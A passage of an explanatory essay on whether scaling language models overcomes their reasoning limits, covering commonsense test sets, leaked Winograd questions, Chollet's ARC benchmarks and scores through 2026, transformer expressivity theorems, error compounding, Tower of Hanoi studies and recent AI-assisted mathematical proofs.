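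Marcus also offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures if they had a day's access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected them to. The bet couldn't have settled much, since it set no failure rate, and a model that is right 95% of the time would still get about 15 of 300 questions wrong. Alexander also reported that a five-year-old got 73% of Marcus's questions right, compared with 63% for GPT-3, and people don't conclude from a child's mistakes that she has no model of the world.

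Asked whether each scaled-up model would avoid its predecessor's blunders, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples...*, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". He added that even if they did, it wouldn't show that the models were approaching general intelligence. On that view, the lists can only provide evidence against the models.

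Marcus got better evidence by repeating the whole set. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) gave 80 of their questions to the newer GPT-3. It got 50% right, while the older version had got 45% of the tests right in 2020. Some answers had got worse. Asked how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join, the old version correctly answered seven and the new one gave five.

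They pointed out that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not decline. This matters when answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model gets each question right half the time, at random. If someone retests it only on the questions it got wrong, the unchanged model will get about half of them right and seem to have improved.

The 50% figure is harsh, because the questions were hard and the grading was strict. One answer sensibly suggested asking the waiter for a soup spoon, but was marked wrong because it also mentioned a fork. With 80 questions, a five-point change could easily be due to chance. But the result shows that Alexander's six questions exaggerated the improvement between those two versions.

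The comparison was weaker evidence about what would happen next, because both versions belonged to the GPT-3 family and so it couldn't show what a much larger model would do. Alexander was right that current chatbots would correctly answer the questions about the trophies, the cookies and the dining table, and they now answer the ones about the frogs and the dead cow too.

### Leaked questions and new wordings

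Once a question is on the Web, a later model may have seen it, along with discussions of the right answer. Marcus raised this possibility about his own examples because the training data was secret. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, describes a case that looked suspicious. GPT-3 had earlier produced elaborate nonsense about why Donald Trump's tweets might predict distant economic events. When asked again later, it answered every time that there was no known reason for the correlation.

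Somebody may have corrected that answer by hand. OpenAI had also begun training GPT-3 on human examples and ratings, which could make its answers more cautious and uniform. Alexander tried to rule out hand-made fixes by asking a similar question alongside each of Marcus's, and found no sign of them. Davis (2022), in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, still collected new failures within about two weeks, though he called the collection "somewhat cherry-picked". He left out his Winograd schemas because he had been confident that GPT-3 would do well on them.

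Gevers and colleagues tested the effect of wording more systematically in 2025. They rewrote WinoGrande's validation questions and 100 of the original Winograd sentences so that the missing noun comes at the end. They tested models with openly available weights, including Meta's Llama 2 and the Pythia research models.

| Model | WinoGrande, original | WinoGrande, reworded | Winograd, original | Winograd, reworded |
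|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 54% | 53% | 71% | 50% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 63% | 52% | 79% | 49% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 69% | 58% | 86% | 54% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 78% | 70% | 88% | 66% |

Leaked test questions probably explain part of this. One large public training corpus contained 58% of the Winograd sentences, but only 22 of WinoGrande's 1,267 validation questions. Rewording lowered the largest Llama 2's score by 22 points on the Winograd sentences and by 8 points on WinoGrande, as one would expect if it had memorised some of the Winograd sentences. But leaks can't explain everything, because the largest Pythia still lost 11 points on WinoGrande, even though its training data contained none of the validation questions.

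The scoring method may account for some of the rest. In the original version, the program compares how probable the same closing words are after each noun. In the reworded version, it compares the probabilities of the nouns themselves, so a more common noun can have an advantage. Gevers and colleagues consider this the better measure because the model has to choose from the context alone, but the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Such details can matter a lot. Google reported 84% on WinoGrande for its largest Gemma 2 model, whereas Gevers and colleagues measured 66%.

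The tested models date from 2022 to 2024, so the drop is weak evidence about the chatbots of 2026. The results are more useful for checking whether size helped on questions in an unfamiliar form. It didn't help Pythia, whose score on the reworded WinoGrande stayed at about 52% as the models grew, but Llama 2's score rose from 58% to 70%. The difference may be partly because Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia.

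## Innate priors: Chollet's ARC puzzles

In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, published a test meant to avoid the problem of leaked questions. Every question has its own rule, and the questions that count toward the official score stay secret.

### Skill that data can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that AI researchers were measuring skill when they should have been measuring how efficiently a system learns. A developer can increase a program's skill by writing knowledge into it or by adding training data. His example is a table that stores game situations with good moves and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough entries, it could beat any video game that generates unlimited data, but it would be no better at learning a new game.

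Chollet thought the deep learning systems of the time worked much like this table. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 had trained on 45,000 years of play and beaten top players. But when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found within days how to beat it reliably.

He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its priors (what it knows at the start) and its experience. Without the weights he gives to different tasks and ways of learning them, his formula is roughly

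$$\text{intelligence}\approx\underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\text{skill}\times\frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}\right].$$

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same tasks, and both start with 10 units of priors. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990, their totals of priors plus experience are 20 and 1,000, so the first is 50 times as intelligent by this measure.

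Comparing people with machines is only fair if both start with similar priors. For the human ones, Chollet relied on a theory from developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, which lists four kinds of innate assumption:

- **Objects:** things hold together, continue to exist, and affect each other only by contact.
- **Goals:** some things are agents that act efficiently to get what they want.
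- **Number:** one can compare, add and subtract small quantities.
- **Basic geometry:** things have distances and directions, and can be inside or outside each other.

He also argued that developers should build these assumptions into any general AI system by hand. Sutton had given the opposite advice earlier that year.

### A puzzle in words

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1), has 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, with an input and an output in each pair. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new input, with every cell correct.

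In one puzzle, the rule is to pick the shape that appears most often. In a simplified version, the first input might contain three blue crosses and one red hook, and the output might be a small grid with one blue cross. The rule could be "copy the blue shape", "copy the cross" or "copy the most common shape". The second input contains two blue crosses and four red hooks, and the output is a red hook, which rules out the first two rules. The test input contains two blue crosses, one red hook and three green squares, so the answer is a green square.

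Solving it takes three of the four priors. The solver has to see touching cells as one object, recognise the same shape in different places, and compare small numbers. A system that had only learned which colours tend to be right would fail, because green was never the answer before.

Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique seemed able to approach ARC. He did not say when this might change, but he allowed that methods derived from deep learning might someday generalise better.

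### Scores from 2020 to 2026

The first ARC competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests. Language models did much worse for years. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet reports that GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 nearly 0% and GPT-4o 5%. Specialised systems improved faster, raising the record from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 competition (ARC Prize, 2024).

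In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 to solve each puzzle, a fifth of what o3 cost per puzzle with six attempts.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but the puzzles take more steps of reasoning. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the original. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that every puzzle was solvable, though not necessarily all by the same person. The best competition entry that year got 24%. By March 2026, The Decoder was calling both versions effectively saturated. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four competition teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2026.

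ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people took on their first try, so a system that solves a level can still lose points by taking too many actions.

The table adds July figures from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and sends the model's moves back.

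| Date | Test | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 0% | |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 5% | |
| Dec 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 per puzzle |
| Dec 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 per puzzle |
| Nov 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC, competition winner | 24% | $0.20 per puzzle |
| Dec 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Yi-Chia Chen, competition winner | 91.25% | |
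| Mar 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best model at launch | 0.51% | |
| Jul 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| Sep 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | $26,098 in total |
| Sep 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% | $18,817 in total |
| Dec 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard harness | 81.2% | |
| Dec 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, provider's harness | 100% | |

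The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 comes from about 500 members of the public. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished that level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. In one of its runs with the provider's harness, GPT-6 Astra beat this baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games, and acknowledged that this was wrong.

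People are still much cheaper. The foundation paid them about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed. At those rates, the cost of Astra's 99.9% run would pay people to complete more than 1,000 games, far more than the test contains.

### What the successful systems did differently

GPT-3 had to write the answer grid straight away, using weights fixed before it saw the puzzle. The systems that did well spent computation on each new puzzle before answering.

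The 2020 winner searched over programs. For the puzzle about the most common shape, a program might be "find the objects, group identical ones, keep the largest group, crop to one copy". The search tries combinations of such operations and keeps any program that turns every example input into the right output. With 100 operations there are 100 million programs of four steps and 10 billion of five, so plain search soon becomes too slow.

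Another method, test-time training, produced the jump in 2024. The network keeps adjusting its weights using the examples in the puzzles it has to solve. Vakde describes an extreme case in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. A small transformer started from random weights and trained for an hour and a half on the public puzzles, including the examples, but not the answers, from the ones it would be tested on. It also learned a separate vector for each puzzle. It had no pretraining on text, yet it scored far above GPT-4o, though on the public puzzles rather than the secret ones.

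o3 used long chains of thought. The token counts that ARC Prize published work out to about 56,000 tokens per attempt, roughly the length of a short novel. Chollet guessed that o3 was searching over possible chains of thought, with another model judging which looked promising. He called this a program search in which the programs are written in plain language, but he was speculating, since OpenAI hadn't explained how o3 worked.

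By 2026 the best systems combined these methods. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an openly available language model. For ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model write programs and test them on the examples, and another step revises their answers. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the model tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. The entry scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards.

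This is close to what Chollet recommended in 2019, when he described ARC as a problem of writing programs from examples. But he also thought someone would first need to turn core knowledge into a special programming language, and called this critical to progress. The language models in the table are general-purpose systems, and as far as anyone outside the companies knows, nobody wrote such a language for them. Vakde's network had little built in beyond the layout of the grids. Apparently a network can learn enough about objects and counting from data, so these priors don't have to be innate.

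Built-in priors can still save a lot of computation. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used a program search guided by core knowledge, with no neural network. The search solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC's network, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

### What Chollet changed his mind about

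Chollet called o3 a "genuine breakthrough" and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". In his view, earlier language models stored millions of small programs and could fetch the right one, but couldn't combine them into a new program for a new task. ARC Prize announced that o3 had fixed this. That was a large concession, because it meant abandoning the premise that systems built on such models lack this ability.

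Chollet still didn't concede that scaling had worked. He wrote that nobody could have gotten o3's results by spending more computation on GPT-4, and that training bigger versions of the same model on more data "is not enough". The scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4o support him, and in March 2026 *ARC-AGI-3* reported that the newest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they couldn't reason before answering. His claim that "architecture is everything" is too strong, though, because o3's results don't show that its network had a new design. The difference may have been in how OpenAI trained it and how long it ran.

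He also became more cautious about what passing the test would mean. In 2019 he suggested that a program with human-level ARC scores could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but called this "highly speculative". By 2024 he was saying that passing ARC did not amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. He said he had made the first point dozens of times that year, starting before o3's result.

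*ARC-AGI-3*, which lists Chollet as the benchmark's designer, identified a new limit. It argued that models reason well only in fields they know a lot about and where their answers can be checked exactly, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on games designed to require no outside knowledge. ARC Prize, in a post that Chollet reviewed, called this a major milestone but again said it wasn't AGI, because the games have fixed rules and the real world is more open-ended.

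### Objections to the test

Some critics think the early scores mostly showed that language models read grids badly. A model receives the grid as a row-by-row list of numbers. In a grid 20 cells wide, a cell and the one directly below it are at least 20 tokens apart, so the cells of a vertical line are scattered through the list. Vakde avoided this problem by giving his network each cell's position in the grid. The objection is reasonable for GPT-3, whose 0% could reflect poor reading, poor reasoning or both. But o3 did well on grids written as text, so the format didn't rule out a good score. *ARC-AGI-3* says the games should test reasoning rather than perception, which is why they are turn-based. Players therefore don't need quick reflexes, but a large grid of numbers is still just as hard to read.

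Scores also depend on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official harness had held back GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. With them, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Zeng and colleagues got 99% on the public games by having existing Claude models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened, though they reran low-scoring games on a stronger model and kept the better result. Even so, the scores from early 2026 clearly underestimated what the models could do. The foundation now publishes results from both harnesses. It argues that the standard one allows a fair comparison between companies and that an AGI should be able to manage with it.

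A more serious objection uses Chollet's own theory, in which training a model on huge numbers of ARC-like puzzles can give it skill without intelligence. OpenAI trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. This was legitimate, since Chollet had suggested using them to teach a system the priors. But *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that newer models have probably seen far more. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. As evidence, the paper cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

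This weakens the high scores on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 as evidence of efficient learning. It doesn't fully account for them, because each secret puzzle still has its own rule to work out. Frieder's system trained no weights on the test games, and the foundation has advised test designers to make their secret tasks unlike the public ones. The companies haven't said how much they practised on similar games, so outsiders can't use Chollet's formula to calculate their models' efficiency. Cost is an imperfect substitute. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by more than a thousandfold.

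A high ARC score may also be weak evidence of any ability beyond solving puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC could measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet listed this among ARC's weaknesses in 2019, when nobody had checked whether ARC scores predicted anything else. *PotARCin* (2026) examines the narrower question of whether a model that solves a puzzle can reuse the rule in closely related tasks.

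Finally, each time models catch up, the foundation releases a harder version. *ARC-AGI-3* accepts this and calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target". But the new versions weren't simply responses to models catching up, since work on ARC-AGI-2 began in 2022, well before o3, and in 2019 Chollet had already suggested an interactive test that would measure how much feedback a solver needs. He also argued then that skill at any single task, such as chess, can't show that a machine is intelligent, because the machine may not have acquired the skill the way a person would.

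Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. It took five years for a model to reach 85% on the original ARC, and six months for one to get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and according to Faisal, it will require inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones. If ordinary people also find that hard, a low AI score will no longer show the gap Chollet described.

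## Limits on reasoning: proofs, long calculations and puzzles

The ARC scores jumped once models began to work on a puzzle before answering it. Theoretical computer scientists had already proved that a transformer that answers immediately is a fairly weak kind of computer, however much data it trains on. These proofs provide the most rigorous argument for doubting scaling, but the strength of that argument depends on exactly what they assume.

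### Odd, even and nested brackets

The standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. A person can do this by remembering "odd" or "even" and switching at every 1. A recurrent network can do the same because it reads one symbol at a time and updates its state. A transformer processes all positions at once, in a fixed number of layers, with no running state. Each position collects information from the others through attention, which takes a weighted average of their vectors.

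Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, showed that when attention averages over a string, each digit has less effect as the string gets longer. If attention spreads evenly over 1011, the average is 0.75, and flipping one digit changes it by 0.25. In a string of 1,000 digits, flipping one changes the average by only 0.001, although it still changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Hahn proved that a whole transformer has a similar limit, because changing any one symbol except the last changes the final vector by at most a constant divided by the length of the input. As strings get longer, the network's outputs for odd and even strings become almost the same, so its predictions end up little better than chance.

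The same thing happens with nested brackets. After "([" the next closing bracket must be square, and after "((" it must be round. In a long string, a single distant symbol can determine which bracket is correct, but its influence on the output is tiny.

Hahn's limits apply as input length grows without bound. For any maximum length, some transformer can handle every string up to that length. Hahn wrote that the results are not necessarily conclusive evidence about practical systems. He also pointed out that people struggle with deeply nested sentences.

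Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, then constructed a transformer that computes parity correctly at every length, though transformers may still struggle to learn to do so. The construction is consistent with Hahn's result about averaging, which limits how confident the network can be but still allows its answer to fall on the right side of 50%. They also showed that layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales vectors, can make the network arbitrarily confident.

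### What fits in a fixed number of layers

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a broader limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They compared transformers with circuits made of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. They proved that if a transformer's numbers have limited precision, a circuit of constant depth can do anything the transformer does in one pass. A longer input needs a wider circuit but not a deeper one. Computer scientists call the problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰.

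Parity is in TC⁰. If T₁ is 1 when the string contains at least one 1, T₂ is 1 when it contains at least two, and so on, then

$$\text{parity}=T_1-T_2+T_3-T_4+\dots$$

For 1011, this gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, which means the number of 1s is odd. For a string of any length, one layer of gates does the counting and a little more circuitry combines the results.

Some other problems seem to need a long chain of steps with no shortcut. One is working out the final order of five different cups after someone swaps pairs of them a thousand times, since each swap acts on the result of the one before. Other examples are checking whether a network of one-way streets has a route from one point to another, and solving a system of linear equations. Researchers believe these problems are outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note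 that TC⁰ might even equal P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of the input's length.

Developers can train transformers on huge amounts of text because they process all positions in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal concluded that any equally parallel design would probably have the same limit, and called this "a potential inherent weakness of the scaling paradigm". A larger network may have more layers, but the number of layers still doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

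However, they stated that their proof doesn't cover a model that conditions on its own previous output. GPT-2 and its successors do this whenever they write more than one token.

### Why written steps lift the bound

To find the parity of 1011, a model can write a running tally: odd, odd, even, odd. A shallow network can easily produce each word, because it depends only on the previous word and the next digit. The network runs again for every token, and these passes happen in sequence, so the depth of the computation grows with the length of the working. The model can also keep track of the five cups by writing their order after each swap.

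Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, generalised this to Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape. At each step, it reads the symbol under the head, writes a new one, moves one square and updates its internal state. A transformer can carry out one such step per written token, if the token records the new state, the symbol written and the move. It has no tape, so it has to work out what is under the head:

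1. It adds up the moves so far to find the head's position.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was there.
3. It looks up what the machine wrote at that step.

Say the head starts at square 0, writes "a" and moves right, writes "b" and moves right, then writes "c" and moves left. The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is now at square 1. It was last there in the second step, when it wrote "b", so it now reads "b".

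Attention computes averages, so after i steps the transformer has the position x only as x/i, and it can't directly compare values divided by different numbers. But it can also compute 1/i, and rescaling the pair (x/i, 1/i) to a fixed length gives the same vector as rescaling (x, 1), whatever i is. Two positions are then equal exactly when their rescaled vectors match.

The table shows what transformers can compute with different amounts of written working, based on two surveys, one by Merrill and Sabharwal and one by Kolaitis and Sengupta.

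| Written steps, for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, such as parity |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Anything that needs a fixed amount of memory and one step per symbol, such as the cups |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that transformers can always solve more problems if they are allowed enough additional steps. For example, raising the limit from n to n^1.01 steps lets them solve problems they could not solve before.

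These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also use idealised transformers, though Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with standard attention can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much they can write. In 2023 Merrill and Sabharwal thought so many passes through a large model would probably be too expensive, but a year later o3 was writing about 56,000 tokens per attempt at an ARC puzzle.

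The circuit argument was right that a single pass through a network has a limit that size alone won't remove. But it wasn't a good reason to expect progress to stall, because developers could run the same network repeatedly.

### When errors multiply

A long chain of steps brings its own problem, since one mistake can ruin the answer. Yann LeCun made this an argument against autoregressive models, which write one token at a time and base each on the ones before. His slides, as PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports, gave the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as

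$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n,$$

where e is the chance that any one token leaves the set of correct answers.

| Accuracy per step | All 100 steps correct | All 1,000 steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

LeCun accepted that training could reduce the error rate e but argued that it couldn't remove the problem. Under his formula, however, cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a model produce an answer ten times as long with the same chance of success. The formula therefore predicts that progress will stall only if the error rate stops falling.

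Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the formula also assumes errors are equally likely at every step, independent of each other, and impossible to recover from. The last assumption is the weakest. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 1% of steps, notices 90% of its mistakes at once, and redoes those steps. About 0.1% of steps then stay wrong, and the chance of getting all 100 steps right rises from 37% to 90%.

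A model may also notice a mistake later. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, derived a formula that allows for this. If ε is the chance of going wrong at each step and c is at most the chance of getting back on track, then the probability sₙ of being right after n steps satisfies

$$s_n\le(1-\epsilon-c)\,s_{n-1}+c,$$

and this upper bound levels off at c/(c + ε). With ε at 1% and c at 0.1%, it levels off at 9%. With c at 10%, it levels off at 91%, however long the calculation. Dziri and colleagues assumed that c was much smaller than ε, because they were thinking of a model that gets back to the right answer only by luck. A model that checks its work doesn't depend on luck.

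In March 2024 LeCun made a related argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said that a language model does a fixed amount of computation per token, whereas people think for longer about harder questions. He expected many systems to plan their answers within a few years, but thought their design would be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive models. OpenAI released its first reasoning model six months later. These models have the ability LeCun said was missing, because they spend more computation on harder questions by writing more, but contrary to his prediction they are still autoregressive and write one token at a time.

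### Multiplying by hand

Dziri and colleagues tested their argument on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%, and accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew to five digits.

They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but did very badly on larger ones. Training it on worked solutions, with every partial product and carry written out, gave the same result, as did training it for far longer, at a cost of $50,000.

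The errors suggested that GPT-3 had learned fragments of calculations instead of a method. It often got the first and last digits right, since these depend mostly on the first and last digits of the two numbers. When it multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit ones, a size it hadn't trained on, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one mistake in the working, so it evidently wasn't using all of the working to reach them. Dziri and colleagues also found that a model was more likely to be right when the same partial calculations had occurred often in its training data.

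This was good evidence about models trained to imitate worked solutions. But a computer program had generated the solutions used to train GPT-3, and they contained no mistakes, so they included no examples of noticing and correcting an error. Later reasoning models are also trained with rewards for correct final answers, which favours any behaviour that catches errors.

Progress was quick. In September 2024 the computer scientist Yuntian Deng tested OpenAI's o1 on multiplying numbers of up to 20 digits. It was fairly accurate up to nine digits by nine, while GPT-4o struggled beyond four by four. In a more recent test, the programmer Simon Willison reports that a model answered 167 of 169 arithmetic problems correctly, with one attempt at each. The pessimistic formulas leave out the kind of recovery the model made in one of the larger calculations, when it wrote "Wait, let me redo this more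 carefully", lined up two 13-digit numbers, and added them column by column.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple looked for the same weakness in reasoning models. They used four puzzles that can be made harder by adding pieces. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 10 need 1,023. A program checked every move. The researchers compared versions of Claude and DeepSeek models with and without long reasoning, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini.

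Models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models, or better, on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but every model scored zero on the hardest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks. They also wrote less as the puzzles became too hard, although they had room to write more. Giving them the algorithm didn't help much.

A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), attributed the models' failures to the test. A full solution for 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. At roughly ten tokens per move, listing them all would take over 300,000 tokens, about five times the models' output limit. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, several models solved the 15-disk puzzle with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens.

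The limit on output rules out the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those with more than 12 disks. But it can't explain the failures at 8 disks, where the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. Writing a program is also a different task from listing the moves, because the solution is in many programming textbooks and a computer, not the model, carries out the moves. The replies show that the models knew the method, but in the original experiment they made mistakes when they carried it out move by move.

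A sudden drop to zero doesn't mean that reasoning has broken down, either, because a modest weakness can easily look like a collapse. A player who makes one mistake every 40 moves has about a 0.2% chance of finishing the 8-disk puzzle. A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, though, since it would also have caused more failures on small puzzles than the models had.

Some of the larger versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, have no solution, and critics objected that the models got zero for not solving them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both experiments. Models still had trouble at around 8 disks, but they solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers when given only solvable ones.

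Elliot Meyerson and colleagues went much further with the Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They asked a small language model for one move at a time, repeated each request, and chose the move by a vote among the answers. The system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. This shows that errors need not build up if something checks each step, but it isn't evidence that the model could plan, because the prompt explained the strategy.

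### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

Iris van Rooij and colleagues made a much more general claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They argued that no practical learning method, transformer-based or otherwise, can produce human-like behaviour from data about people. They imagined an engineer who could collect as many examples as she liked of situations and how a person might behave in them. She had to find a program, below a certain size, that picked a suitable behaviour at least slightly more often than chance.

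The proof works by reduction, showing that a fast solution to one problem would also solve another. If the engineer had a fast method that always worked, she could use it to distinguish data that some short program fits perfectly from data on which no short program beats chance. Shuichi Hirahara had proved in 2022 that a problem of this kind is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that human-like AI is out of reach in the short run and that existing systems are at best "decoys".

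Michael Guerzhoy, who also criticised the octopus argument, replied that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof rules out a method that works for every possible pattern of situations and behaviours, but the engineer needs one that works for people. A method for every pattern would have to handle encryption, for example, where a short program with a secret key turns messages into text that looks random. No known method could learn to predict that text from examples. Nobody thinks human behaviour is scrambled in this way, and children learn a good deal of it by watching.

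The proof also uses no facts about human behaviour. If it worked, it would also show that no program can learn to read handwritten digits, which neural networks were doing in the 1990s. Language models already do far better than chance at continuing human text. For the argument to hold, its supporters would need to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Guerzhoy adds that they would also have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the inductive biases of real learning methods.

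In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held assumption that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). None of the arguments in this section depended on that hypothesis. Hahn's theorems and the circuit bound need no unproved assumption, though the claim that particular problems lie beyond the bound assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than classes such as P. Le and colleagues rely on a theorem from the 1960s about running time. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithm, even one that uses random choices. Their assumption could still be true, because P versus NP remains open, but NP-hardness is now a weaker reason to expect running time to grow exponentially.

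Some theorems about transformers did lose their support. In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song used the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that, in general, no algorithm can compute attention in much less than quadratic time. Their result was about how fast attention can be computed, not which problems a transformer can solve.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematical proofs severely test the argument about compounding errors, because one false step can invalidate everything after it. Language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and a year later they were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least ten years. Willison (2026) reports that each result cost under $2,000, but notes that OpenAI didn't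 say how many other problems it had tried without success.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

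If a model had to get every line of a 17-million-line proof right the first time, an error rate of one in 17 million lines would leave only a 37% chance of a correct proof. No model is that accurate. But a proof checker rejects a bad step, and the model can try again, so its errors don't accumulate.

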